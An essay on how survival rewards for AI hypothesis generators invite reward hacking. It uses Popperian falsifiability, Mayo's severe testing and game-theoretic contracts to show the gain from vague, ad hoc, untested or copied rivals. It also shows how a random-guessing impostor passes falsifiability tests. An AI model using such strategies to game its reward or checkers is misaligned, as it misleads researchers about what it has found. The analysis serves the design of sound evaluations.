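# Unfalsifiable rival hypotheses as a way to exploit rewards for survival

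## Why a reward for survival favours empty hypotheses

Scientists test an explanation by comparing it with other explanations of the same facts. A doctor who suspects a bacterial infection orders a culture because a virus could have caused the same fever. What people can learn from a test therefore depends a good deal on which alternatives they consider. Finding good alternatives takes work, and AI systems now do some of it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes current "AI scientists" (language models equipped with tools, memory and access to the literature) as combinations of a few recurring parts. One part is a division of labour among several agents, usually including a critic.

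A designer could add another role, the generator. This is a model that proposes a rival to the main hypothesis, the explanation currently in favour. Someone then chooses an experiment, runs it, and compares the result with both hypotheses. The generator needs some incentive to propose good rivals, and an obvious one is a survival reward, given whenever the experiment fails to refute its rival. For a machine, the reward is a numerical score that training pushes upward. A human scientist rewarded on the same terms would face the same incentive.

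A reward for survival addresses a real problem. A generator with no stake in its rival hypothesis can propose one that any test will refute, which makes the main hypothesis look better than it should. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2026) discusses a toy case in *Severe Testing*. A researcher believes that 90% of swans are white, and the only rival hypothesis is that all swans are black. One white swan refutes the rival but does little to rule out other percentages. Even if only 30% of the observed swans had been white, the 90% hypothesis would still have beaten the all-black one, because nobody had proposed 30%. Under a survival reward, the proposer of the all-black hypothesis would earn nothing.

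Some evidence also suggests that models offer too few distinct alternatives by default. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural-science domains and found that the answers converged in meaning. They suspect preference optimisation, the stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers human raters like. The experiment is consistent with that cause but does not isolate it. Whatever the cause, a designer who wants real competition for the main hypothesis has a reason to reward models for proposing rival hypotheses.

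### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose the test has a fixed list of possible outcomes, and let A(R) be the set of outcomes that a rival R permits. The test refutes R if the outcome falls outside A(R), so R survives with probability P(A(R)), the total probability of the outcomes it permits.

If the generator loosens the rival so that it permits additional outcomes as well as all the earlier ones, the rival's chance of survival becomes P(A(R)) plus the probability of the added outcomes. Probabilities are never negative, so loosening never lowers the chance of survival, and it raises that chance whenever the added outcomes have any probability of happening. A rival that permits every outcome is certain to survive, so no other rival can earn a higher reward.

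If a test has ten equally likely outcomes and the generator cannot predict which one will occur, a rival hypothesis that permits one outcome survives 10% of the time. A rival that permits five outcomes survives 50% of the time, and a rival that permits all ten always survives.

The reward gives the generator no incentive to learn about the problem. If the generator has studied the problem and correctly gives the seventh outcome a 60% chance, a rival that commits to that outcome survives 60% of the time, while the empty rival always survives. At best, when the generator is certain of the result, a rival that commits to it survives as often as the empty one.

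More testing does not help either. Over ten independent tests of this kind, a rival that permits nine outcomes in each test survives all ten about 35% of the time, and one that permits five survives about 0.1% of the time. The empty rival always survives, so its advantage grows with the number of tests.

Real measurements are noisy, and few results contradict a hypothesis outright. Statisticians therefore set a range of results close enough to the prediction to count as agreement. The derivation still holds when that range replaces A(R). For example, a rival that predicts a temperature rise between 0 and 50 degrees will survive more often than one that predicts a rise between 20 and 22.

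AI researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. The designer wanted rivals that could help refute the main hypothesis, but the rule rewards rivals that cannot be refuted themselves. This can happen without the generator intending to cheat, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If loosely worded rivals score higher, the model will write more of them.

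This case rests on argument, because no published experiment appears to have trained a generator of rival hypotheses on survival alone. Nobody has therefore measured how far or how fast such a generator would drift towards empty hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues sampled hypotheses from existing models without training any model on a new reward. The derivation gives the direction of the pressure but not its strength. The strength would depend on how much the generator's wording varies before training, since training can only reinforce what the model sometimes produces. It would also depend on whether the adjudicator (whoever decides if a rival is testable, plausible or refuted) rejects the more obviously empty hypotheses.

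### Four ways to survive at little risk

A rival hypothesis that openly permitted every result would be easy to spot, but the following example shows four less obvious ways to make one safe from refutation. A grower's tomato plants are turning yellow, and the main hypothesis is that the soil lacks nitrogen. To test this, the grower feeds nitrogen to half the plants and compares leaf colour after three weeks.

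A vague rival might be that "the plants are suffering from several interacting stresses". If the fed plants turn green, its defender can say that nitrogen relieved one of the stresses; if they stay yellow, that the others were stronger. Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, a lecture on his own work, called this kind of vagueness the soothsayer's trick and accused astrologers of it. His better-known example is psychoanalysis. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save a child. A follower of Freud could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation, and a follower of Alfred Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority. Popper's friends thought the theories' great strength was that they always fit. A rival of this sort is unfalsifiable in principle, at least as worded, because no reading on any instrument, however good, would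 contradict it.

A hypothesis with enough adjustable parts can fit everything, even if it is mathematically exact rather than loosely worded. Astronomers postulate haloes of unseen "dark matter" around galaxies to explain why the outer stars orbit so fast. *Cosmology and convention* (2017) points out that when astronomers model a single galaxy, they vary the halo until it fits, and that they can match essentially any observed pattern of speeds this way. The paper grants that the hypothesis is less flexible about averages over many galaxies.

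A rival hypothesis that predicts nothing about the test being run is harder to object to. Suppose the generator proposes that a virus carried by whitefly is yellowing the leaves. This is a respectable hypothesis, and an existing laboratory assay could refute it. But it implies nothing about how the leaves will respond to nitrogen, so it survives the feeding trial whatever happens. Sometimes the right test has yet to be invented. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Popper's own example of Copernicus's sun-centred system, which at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it and became testable when later astronomers found ways to check it. If the generator had written "some unknown pathogen" instead of naming a virus, the problem would be worse, because no number of failed searches can show that something exists nowhere.

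An ad hoc rival starts out falsifiable. Suppose the generator proposes that overwatering has damaged the roots, so fertiliser will not help. The fed plants turn green, which refutes this hypothesis. The generator then adds that the fertiliser must have contained something that revived the roots, but names no ingredient that anyone could look for. The rival is now unfalsifiable in principle, because the addition cannot be tested independently. If the generator had named an ingredient too scarce for any present laboratory to detect, the rival would be untestable only for lack of instruments. An ad hoc addition can still be true, as some famous ones in astronomy turned out to be.

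The last route is to copy the main hypothesis's prediction. Suppose the generator proposes that the soil holds plenty of nitrogen but that cold roots absorb it poorly, and that a heavier dose makes up the difference. This rival predicts that the fed plants will turn green, exactly as the main hypothesis does. The test can falsify the rival, since both hypotheses fail if the plants stay yellow, but it cannot tell the two apart, as an assay of the soil would. The rival is therefore as likely to survive as the main hypothesis, and copying earns the most reward when the generator expects the main hypothesis to pass.

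The same thing happens with serious theories. According to *Cosmology and convention*, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity give indistinguishable predictions for the very low accelerations at the outskirts of galaxies, so a measurement there cannot decide between them. Arthur Eddington's observations during the solar eclipse of 1919 could decide between them, because the theories disagreed about how far the sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of stars that appeared close to it, and at least one of them had to be wrong. A discriminating experiment is one, like Eddington's, whose likely outcomes differ between the hypotheses.

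### Popper on what a hypothesis forbids

Popper distinguished science from pseudo-science by what a theory rules out. "The more a theory forbids, the better it is", he told his audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his technical account, in which the statements a theory forbids are its potential falsifiers. They have the form "there is an X at Y" and describe something that more than one observer could check. The law of conservation of energy, for example, forbids the statement that a perpetual motion machine is running in a particular place at a particular time. A theory is falsifiable if it has potential falsifiers, whether or not anyone ever observes one. Because this is a logical property, it doesn't depend on the available equipment. Popper conceded that the instruments of 1919 could not settle Einstein's prediction with complete assurance, but held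 that the theory was still clearly refutable.

Falsifiability comes in degrees, and Popper devotes a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934) to them. A theory that forbids more has more content, but it is also less probable because it can go wrong in more ways. Popper concluded that science should prefer improbable theories to safe ones, provided they stand up to testing. He measured a theory's content by its improbability. In the ten-outcome test, the survival reward is P(A(R)) and content with respect to the test is 1 − P(A(R)), so any increase in the reward requires an equal loss of content.

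A rule against unfalsifiable rivals does little on its own. A rival that forbids one of the ten outcomes is falsifiable and still survives 90% of the time, or close to 100% if nobody expects the forbidden outcome. A generator with no knowledge of the subject may also be able to satisfy the rule by choosing at random among falsifiable theories. The rule would also exclude valuable ideas. In the sixteenth century, it would have excluded Copernicus's theory. Popper considered Freud's and Adler's theories irrefutable, but he said that much of what they wrote was of considerable importance and might one day find a place in a testable psychology.

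Popper was more demanding about what happens after a failed prediction. He listed four evasions, which he called conventionalist stratagems. In the greenhouse, the generator could add an untestable hypothesis about the fertiliser, or redefine "yellow". It could question the grower's eyesight. Failing that, it could suggest that a cleverer theorist would find a way to reconcile the rival with the result. He admitted that logic alone forbids none of these, so scientists have to decide not to use them, and he proposed rules to that end:

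- An added hypothesis is acceptable only if the theory forbids more with it than without it.
- A change of definition produces a new theory, which has to face its tests again from the beginning.
- A result that others can reproduce stands unless a counter-experiment overturns it.

Popper also wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Bisht and colleagues similarly propose a central repository that would record every AI-generated hypothesis in advance.

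Rules of this kind would prevent many ad hoc defences of a hypothesis, but someone has to apply them. A prediction always depends on background assumptions as well as on the hypothesis, so when it fails, a generator can nearly always find an assumption to blame. Popper accepted this, and wrote that testing stops when investigators agree to accept some observation. He compared this agreement, on which a survival reward depends, to the verdict of a jury, which follows clear rules but can still be wrong.

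### Mayo on when a pass counts

Popper's rules govern the hypothesis and its defenders, while Mayo's work is about the test. In the talk *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) gives the minimal version, that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people retain it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it. Her later article, which has the same main title, makes this more exact. Data support a hypothesis H only if H agrees with them and, with high probability, H would not have passed the test so well if H were false.

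A reward for survival depends only on the first condition. In the earlier example, if the rival is false and all ten outcomes remain equally likely, the test has a 90% chance of exposing it when it permits one outcome, a 50% chance when it permits five, and no chance when it permits all ten. Survival is therefore weaker evidence for a rival that permits more outcomes.

The severity requirement also deals with the copying rival, which the demand for falsifiability does not exclude. If the soil really does lack nitrogen, the cold-roots story is false but would have passed the feeding trial anyway, so its pass is no evidence against the main hypothesis. The ad hoc rival fails too, because Mayo applies severity to the whole procedure, not just the final wording. If the generator would have patched its rival to fit any result, the rival would have "passed" whatever happened.

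Many Bayesian statisticians reject this account of evidence because they hold that, once the data are in, evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis made them. Mayo's article is a reply to van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend tests based on comparing those probabilities. The disagreement matters little for vague rivals, because this comparison also counts against them. A rival that spread its probability evenly over ten outcomes gave 0.1 to the one that occurred. A main hypothesis that predicted that outcome with certainty gave it 1, so the data favour the main hypothesis by ten to one. Scoring rules for forecasts rely on the same fact.

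The two camps treat the ad hoc rival differently. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard, who observed that for almost any hypothesis there is always the rival that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". This rival gives the data a probability of 1, so no hypothesis can fit better, although its proposer wrote it after seeing the data. Mayo would discount it because of how it came about. A Bayesian can discount it by giving it a very low probability before the test, which seems a fair reply, since countless tailored rivals could fit the data perfectly and they cannot all be probable. But unlike a bare survival reward, Mayo's remedy requires the adjudicator to have a record of how the generator arrived at its rival, and the Bayesian remedy requires the adjudicator to judge how plausible the rival was to begin with.

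The difficulty with severity is that someone must work out how the test would have behaved if the hypothesis were false. This is manageable inside a statistical model, where the alternatives form a definite list, but much harder for an open-ended explanation written in prose. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) provides a manageable example. It tests whether an algorithm, such as one that ranks applicants for admission to a course, is really predicting something impermissible like race or gender. The paper defines an algorithm as flawed if it predicts the impermissible quantity at least as well as it predicts one of the legitimate outcomes, and builds a statistical test that such an algorithm will, with high probability, fail. In the admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race.

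An algorithm that doesn't pass gets no credit, but that doesn't prove it unsound, since the data may have been too weak to show that it was sound. Under a survival reward, it would have received full credit on weak data, and a rival hypothesis that makes no predictions guarantees that the data will be weak.

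## Rivals that predict nothing in automated discovery systems

A system that considers several hypotheses at once but runs one experiment at a time will often get a result that bears on only some of them. Its designers have to decide what happens to a hypothesis that made no prediction about that result. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had to decide this in *ULTRADISCOVERY* for a falsification add-on that they attached to AI agents and tested in a simulated world.

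The world contains 36 objects in five domains. An opening lesson teaches the agent that every visible object is a separate individual, which is false. Objects with the same hidden label are one individual, which can act only once per tick, so its objects take turns. Every 24 ticks the world stalls and resets. The agent has 200 actions to explain the stall, and near the end it must predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never seen.

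### A rule about silence

The add-on keeps a list of up to five rival accounts, which compete with one another rather than with a single main hypothesis. Each account comes with a possible next step for the agent and a prediction of that step's result. Before the agent acts, a language model fills any empty places on the list. It then examines the step attached to the least refuted account, checks whether the log already contains the answer, and names the accounts that the step would tell apart. If the step would separate none of them, the model suggests a better step, which the agent may ignore. After the action, the model marks every account whose prediction the result contradicts, and an account with two marks leaves the list.

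The instructions for proposing accounts are strict. They state that "An entry whose prediction cannot fail is worthless" and that two accounts that predict the same thing everywhere do not count as rivals. In principle, these rules exclude both vague rivals and copies. The instructions for refuting accounts are more lenient. They state that "Silence is not refutation", so an account that predicted nothing about the step stays on the list, as does one that merely looks less likely than before. The prompt describes an empty list of refuted accounts as the normal answer. This is to be expected because each account comes with a prediction about only one step. When the agent takes a step attached to one account, the other four will usually have no stated prediction about the result.

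This logic is sound because a result can refute an account only by contradicting something the account implies. The grower's feeding trial therefore gave no reason to reject the whitefly virus. If the add-on removed accounts that implied nothing about a result, almost every action would eliminate most of the list, and the correct account would be as likely to be removed as a wrong one.

The same rule would become a loophole if survival were rewarded. Let t be the probability that an action tests an account's prediction, and f the probability that the prediction fails when tested. Each action then marks the account with probability tf, and if the actions are independent, the account remains unmarked after n of them with probability (1 − tf)ⁿ. Requiring predictions that can fail keeps f above zero but does not constrain t. Suppose a fairly bold prediction would fail half the time when tested.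 If one action in ten tests it, the account has about a 36% chance of remaining unmarked after 20 actions, and if one in a hundred does, the chance is about 90%. A generator rewarded for survival could therefore propose a falsifiable account whose prediction is tested only by a step that the agent is unlikely ever to take.

This system does not reward survival. Li and colleagues trained no model on it, and they delete the list from the agent's notes before scoring them. The screening step even works mildly against accounts that predict nothing, because an account that has escaped testing is also one of the least refuted, so its own step is considered next. A designer who wanted to reward survival would have good reason to keep that feature and make the agent follow it.

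The falsification add-on changed how agents worked more than what they found. The benchmark counts 18 possible findings, and an agent gets credit for one when it has both gathered the evidence and written down the inference. Li and colleagues tried the add-on with five models in the two conditions where nothing in the starting materials gives away the hidden labels. It added 0.26 findings on average, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.56, so the true gain may be nil. A simpler add-on, which periodically asked a model to summarise and criticise the agent's notes, added 0.23 with about a twentieth of the extra model calls. The falsification add-on had a much clearer effect on testing. The agent never intervened in the world in 18 of 39 runs without an add-on, compared with 5 of 39 runs with the falsification add-on.

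Li and colleagues do not appear to report how many accounts the tests refuted or how many stayed on the list untested. They give the number of extra model calls per run (about 210 in one condition and 163 in the other), but that total combines the calls for proposing, screening and refuting. Rivals that predict nothing may therefore have wasted places on the list, or they may not have mattered. The rest of the results fit at least as well with the explanation that all the rivals shared a wrong assumption. Across eleven models running without add-ons, no agent in these two conditions ever proposed the hidden label. If all five rivals assume that each object is a separate individual, refuting them one after another will not lead to the correct account.

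### POPPER and the opposite default

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that the add-on adapts, called POPPER after the philosopher. It takes the opposite default, treating a hypothesis as unvalidated until enough evidence accumulates in its favour, so a hypothesis that implies nothing testable gets no credit.

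POPPER takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (a signalling molecule of the immune system). It tries to refute the null hypothesis, that the gene has no such role. A language model derives a measurable implication of the null hypothesis, for instance that ZAP70's activity across tissues should not rise and fall with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. A second model writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.

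The system then converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, using the formula e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ at one half, a p-value of 1 gives 0.5 and a p-value of 0.0001 gives 50. POPPER multiplies the e-values together after each test. If the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1, so the running product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. A designer who accepts a 10% rate of false validations can therefore validate the hypothesis when the product reaches 10. This guarantee holds even though the system uses each result to decide whether to run another test, which would invalidate many ordinary ways of combining p-values.

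In the ZAP70 example, the first test found nothing and left the product at 0.5. The second raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth raised the product to 30.78, well past the threshold. The published totals are consistent only if the third test also halved the product, as a p-value of 1 would have done. In this run, a test with no result counted against the hypothesis, whereas a survival reward would have counted it as another success.

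The guarantee assumes that whenever the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of each smaller test is also true. Suppose the first model proposed testing whether ZAP70 is more active in some tissues than in others. It probably is, whatever the gene does to interleukin-2, so a positive result would count as evidence for a hypothesis that didn't predict it. POPPER uses another model call, the relevance checker, to reject such tests. Huang and colleagues tested the checker by shuffling the columns of their datasets, which destroys any real relationship, and counting how often the system still validated a hypothesis. With the checker, it did so in 8.2% of the interleukin-2 cases and 8.5% of the cases about another immune molecule, interferon-gamma, compared with 34% and 30% without it.

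In POPPER, a hypothesis therefore gains nothing by avoiding tests, but it can still gain support from a test on which it has no bearing. The system uses a language model to screen out such tests, and this checker is slightly lenient. When three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests by the checker's criteria, they passed 77% and the checker passed 85%. The choice of model also mattered. When Claude 3.5 Haiku ran the system instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the false validation rate on the interleukin-2 data was 78%. Both models are now old, but the method itself depends on somebody's judgement of relevance. Nobody rewarded the test-designing model for getting hypotheses validated. If someone had, it would probably have drifted towards tests that the checker passes but a person would reject.

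Li and colleagues kept POPPER's practice of screening tests before running them, but replaced the statistics with a count of contradictions. This restored the more generous default, in which an account is kept until results have contradicted it twice.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiCompass, which labels every observation as supporting, conflicting with or neutral towards each hypothesis. A language model then divides its belief among the hypotheses in shares that add up to 1, and the hypothesis with the largest share becomes the main one. A rival with only neutral labels remains under consideration. But when one hypothesis gains belief, others must lose some, and a rival with no support is an obvious candidate. No formula guarantees this, because the model assigns the shares by judgement. EpiCompass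 did better than an adapted version of POPPER on the main measure of three simulated discovery benchmarks, though that comparison tests the whole system, not the neutral label alone.

### Making every rival predict

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires every hypothesis to make predictions. Each hypothesis is a structural causal model, which consists of a diagram of what affects what and an equation for each quantity in it. The equations cover everything the agent can observe, so if an experiment fixes some of the quantities, the model has to predict the rest. A hypothesis about whitefly that implied nothing about leaf colour would be incomplete.

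The agent keeps several such models, usually six. It looks for the experiment on which their predictions differ most and records each model's prediction before running it. Afterwards it revises the models that predicted wrongly. A revision might change a number, alter an equation, or add a hidden variable. The agent discards any revised model that contradicts earlier results or is internally inconsistent.

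Recording predictions in advance also makes it harder to claim later that a hypothesis had implied the result all along. A patched model can still enter the next round, but it has to predict the next experiment like every other candidate. Such patches can be right. In one simulated world, the agent began with a force that weakened in proportion to distance. It later added a term that made the force fade faster at long range, then another that softened it at very short range, and so reached the true law.

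EvoSCM running on GPT-5.5 scored 75% for its explanations on DiscoverPhysics, a set of 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. The basic agent scored 52%, and its prediction error was about a hundred times larger. EvoSCM's explanation score fell to 63% with one candidate instead of six, which supports the idea that rival candidates are useful. It fell to 48% when Zhao and colleagues replaced the causal models with free text, and to 47% when the agent chose experiments at random. None of these variants isolates the effect of requiring predictions, because switching to free text also removed the equations, and no variant in the comparison kept the equations while dropping the advance predictions.

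A rival can also follow the rule while predicting almost nothing. The predictions in EvoSCM come from probability distributions, and an equation with a large enough random term will make almost any result unsurprising. The earlier rival that spread its probability evenly over ten outcomes would also satisfy the rule, since its prediction is numerical and made in advance.

EvoSCM selects hypotheses by survival, dropping models that fail its checks, but nobody trained the underlying language model on that outcome. EvoSCM's low prediction error suggests that the surviving models made substantive predictions. However, the benchmark measured that error outside the selection loop, by comparing the final predictions with the simulated world's true behaviour. A designer who rewarded survival inside the loop and ignored the outside measure would lose this way of checking whether the survivors predict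 anything.

An experiment with real materials shows that a count of successful predictions can mean little. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controlled an automated laboratory for growing thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. Before each film was grown, the agent chose a temperature and committed to a numerical prediction of how well ordered the crystal would be. It alternated between temperatures where it expected success and those where it expected failure. Of its 18 predictions, 15 counted as supported and 3 as refuted.

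The agent learned nearly everything important from its three refuted predictions. It expected a good film at 600 °C and measured a ratio of 0.001, which meant almost no order. It expected a failure at 700 °C and measured 35.6. At 650 °C it predicted 0.2 and measured 54.9, which led it to the best film of the series, 61.6 at 670 °C. Several of its successes were correct predictions of bad films between 250 and 500 °C, made after it had already placed the threshold above 600 °C. Those runs helped rule out a second good region at low temperatures, but a generator rewarded for each successful prediction would have an incentive to keep growing bad films at 250 °C.

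The agent also decided whether each result matched its prediction, and Takahara and colleagues describe no fixed margin of error. The agent's standard for failure seems to have shifted. It counted a prediction of failure at 700 °C as refuted when the film's ratio was 35.6, but counted a later prediction of failure at 750 °C as supported when the ratio was 40.9. By then the agent was presumably predicting a film worse than its best one rather than a disordered one. That may have been a reasonable update, but a generator with a stake in the verdict could use the same freedom to avoid an unfavorable one.

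Adjudicators can screen out some empty predictions by their wording. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to check whether a third party could judge a claim true or false without guessing. The model is told to reject words like "better" or "effective" without a measurable criterion. This would catch the "several interacting stresses" in the greenhouse, but it would pass the earlier prediction of a temperature rise between 0 and 50 degrees, because anyone with a thermometer can check it.

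The final question in UltraDiscovery leaves no room for a broad prediction, because the agent must give three whole numbers and get all of them exactly right. A model that had seen none of the evidence got none of 120 such questions right, so guessing doesn't work. No system made an exact prediction within the normal budget of 200 actions either. One agent answered 16, 1 and 21 when the truth was 16, 1 and 20, and it had listed 20 as a possible value for the last reading. Under an all-or-nothing reward, it would have earned the same as an agent with no idea. A reward that distinguishes between these two agents and still penalises breadth has to take account of how specific a prediction was as well as whether it came true.

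### Answering "Uncertain"

Models also avoid commitment when their task is to check claims. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested whether teams of models that propose, criticise and try to falsify claims accept fewer false ones. It tested five leading models on biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of scientific novelty, and measured the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted claims that are false.

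In many conditions, the error rate among accepted claims was undefined because the models answered "Uncertain" so often that they accepted no claims. They also missed many true claims as a result. Recording those cases as zero errors would have ranked the systems that accepted nothing above all the others.

These models were checking claims, and the benchmark did not train them to abstain, so the result bears on generators of rival hypotheses only by analogy. Still, it shows that current systems can avoid errors by withholding a verdict, even without a reward for doing so. A reward could easily strengthen the habit. Suppose a designer gives a generator 1 point for a prediction that survives, deducts 1 for a prediction that fails, and gives nothing for silence. A prediction with probability p of surviving then scores 2p − 1 on average, so silence scores better whenever p is below one half.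 In the ten-outcome test, a generator with no information about the subject would lose 0.8 points on average by naming one outcome and gain 0.8 by permitting nine. If the designer drops the deduction, silence no longer has an advantage, but the generator again scores highest by permitting everything.

Pushing every model to give a verdict is not a general remedy either. In the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, while GPT-5.4 labelled nearly every claim valid, with a false discovery rate of 75%. Doing so might help the first two, but it would not help GPT-5.4, which already gave a verdict almost every time.

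## A contract that demands falsifiable theories

A generator that loses a point for each failed prediction can still profit despite its ignorance by permitting nearly every outcome, as it did in the ten-outcome test, where all outcomes were equally likely. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011), in *Falsifiability*, showed that a generator that doesn't know the odds can remove the danger of forbidding the most likely outcome by choosing at random which outcome to forbid.

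The economists Olszewski and Sandroni turn Popper's demand for theories that rule something out into a contract between a tester and a self-proclaimed expert. The tester doesn't know how the data will be generated and can't assign probabilities to the possibilities. The expert may know the true probabilities, or he may be an impostor who knows nothing. He can decline the contract and get nothing. If he accepts, then before any data arrive he must announce a theory that declares something impossible. The tester pays him u for the theory, and he suffers a penalty d, larger than u, if the "impossible" thing happens. She wants terms that an informed expert would accept and an impostor would refuse, so that she can tell which he is by whether he accepts.

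### Ten colours in an urn

Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 working paper, also called *Falsifiability*, starts with an urn whose balls come in n possible colours. The expert is either informed, having looked inside the urn, or an impostor who has not. Before the tester draws a ball, the expert must name a colour he claims she cannot draw.

Suppose there are ten colours, a payment of 1 and a penalty of 5. An impostor who always names green gets 1 − 5 = −4 if the urn is full of green balls. Olszewski and Sandroni assume that an impostor judges every plan by its worst case, so he would refuse the contract if he had to fix a colour in advance.

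But the impostor can name a colour at random, giving each a chance of 1/10. Whatever colour the tester draws, the probability that the impostor named it is 1/10. His expected payoff is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 for any urn, including one full of green balls, so even an extreme pessimist accepts those terms. With n colours the expected payoff is u − d/n, so the impostor accepts whenever u ≥ d/n.

If the tester lowers the payment to 0.4, naming a colour at random loses 0.1 on average, so the impostor stays away. But some informed experts stay away too. An informed expert names the rarest colour, whose share of the urn is at most 1/n, because n larger shares would add up to more than the whole. In an evenly filled urn the share is exactly 1/10, so the expert's knowledge gives him no advantage over a guess and he also expects to lose 0.1. Olszewski and Sandroni want a contract that an informed expert will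 accept whatever he has seen, which requires u ≥ d/n, but the impostor accepts under the same condition.

An expert who had looked into an urn without green balls would gladly take 0.4, so the lower offer does separate him from an impostor. It fails Olszewski and Sandroni's standard only because the expert must be willing to accept "whatever he has seen", and one who had seen an evenly mixed urn would refuse. The original contract doesn't serve that expert well either. If all ten colours are in the urn, any colour may come up, but he has to report otherwise to get paid.

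A stricter demand for content, such as requiring the expert to rule out j colours instead of one, doesn't help. The j rarest colours make up at most j/n of the urn, and a random set of j colours includes the drawn one with probability j/n. The payment needed to guarantee that an informed expert accepts therefore rises in step with the payment at which a random guess breaks even. If the expert must rule out nine colours, which amounts to predicting the tenth, the tester has to offer at least 4.5 against a penalty of 5, which is enough for a blind guess to break even.

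### Theories about an endless future

A single draw gives the tester little chance to catch a guesser. In the general model, she tests forever, observing one outcome per period. A theory gives the probability of each next outcome after every possible history. It is falsifiable if, after any history, it rules out some continuation, so the expert's theory is never safe from refutation.

Olszewski and Sandroni prove that demanding falsifiable theories does not deter impostors. However small the payment and however large the penalty, an impostor can pick a falsifiable theory at random in a way that makes his expected payoff positive for every possible sequence of data.

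The proof gives the impostor a method. Suppose each period's outcome is a yes or a no. He divides the future into blocks of 10 periods, 11 periods, 12 periods and so on. For each block he tosses coins to pick one exact sequence, and his theory rules out that sequence. The first block has 1,024 possible sequences, so the data match the forbidden one with probability 1/1,024. The probability is 1/2,048 for the second block and keeps halving after that. The chance that the data ever match a forbidden sequence is therefore at most 1/512. With a payment of 1 and a penalty of 100, he can expect at least 1 − 100/512, or about 0.80. If the penalty is 100,000, he can start with a block of 20 periods and expect about 0.81.

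His theory is always falsifiable because another block with a forbidden sequence always lies ahead. Apart from those sequences, it treats every outcome as equally likely, so the tester could have written all of it herself. Olszewski and Sandroni accept that falsifiability separates theories that data can refute from theories that data cannot. They argue that this works for a theory somebody has simply handed over, but stops working once the theory's author wants it to survive.

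### Paying for success and charging for failure

To find out whether a different contract would do better, Olszewski and Sandroni divide the alternatives by who pays after the data come in. Under a verification contract, the expert may pay a fee at the start, but afterwards he can only receive money, when the data agree with his theory. Under a refutation contract, he may receive money at the start, but afterwards he can only pay, when the data disagree.

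A survival reward is a verification contract, since the generator gains something if its rival survives and loses nothing if it doesn't. The most relevant result for rival generators is therefore the one on verification, which shows that, under mild technical conditions, an expert who could become informed at some cost prefers to remain ignorant, however small the cost. Suppose the tester lists, for every hypothesis, the results that would count as agreement, and draws up the lists so that the true hypothesis, whatever it is, would pass with probability 95%. A generator that knows nothing can then choose hypotheses at random and pass with a probability as close to 95% as it likes, whatever the data turn out to be. In the earlier arithmetic, the empty rival won because the generator was free to permit every result. Here an ignorant generator can do well even though the tester can attach a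 list of fatal results to every hypothesis.

The argument treats the situation as a game between the expert and nature. If the expert knew the odds by which nature picks the data, he could announce those odds as his theory and earn what an informed expert earns. He therefore has a good reply to each way nature might choose. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, he also has a single random strategy that does almost as well against every choice nature could make. The theorem proves that this strategy exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and finding it may be hard. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni mention work by Fortnow and Vohra on a test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. A real generator might therefore do worse than the theorem allows.

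Refutation contracts can work, though the one that demands falsifiable theories does not. The working paper builds a successful one from Popper's example of white swans. The tester pays the expert a small sum δ at the start. She then uses his theory to calculate how late the first non-white swan would have to arrive to surprise him. If it does arrive that late, he pays a penalty of 1.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and an expert is "surprised" by an event if his theory gave it a probability of at most 5%. An expert who says that each swan is white with probability 90% gives a probability of 0.9^m to the first m swans all being white, which falls below 5% at m = 29. For an expert who says 50%, it falls below 5% at m = 5. If either expert is right, he expects to lose at most 0.05 in penalties and to keep at least 0.05.

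An impostor can again pick his theory at random, but every theory has a finite limit, so some number is large enough that his pick has at least a 90% chance of having a limit below it. If the tester sees that many white swans and then a black one, the impostor pays the penalty with probability at least 90%, and his expected payoff is at most 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Since he judges by the worst case, he refuses the contract. He can't spread his risk evenly as he did over the urn's ten colours, because no random choice gives equal probability to each of infinitely many waiting times.

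This contract is a weak safeguard in practice because, as Olszewski and Sandroni point out, the impostor fails only if the data take this one peculiar form. An impostor who thought a late black swan unlikely would accept the contract and probably keep the money. The swan contract therefore works only against an extremely pessimistic impostor, whereas the falsifiability contract fails even against him, and so against every impostor.

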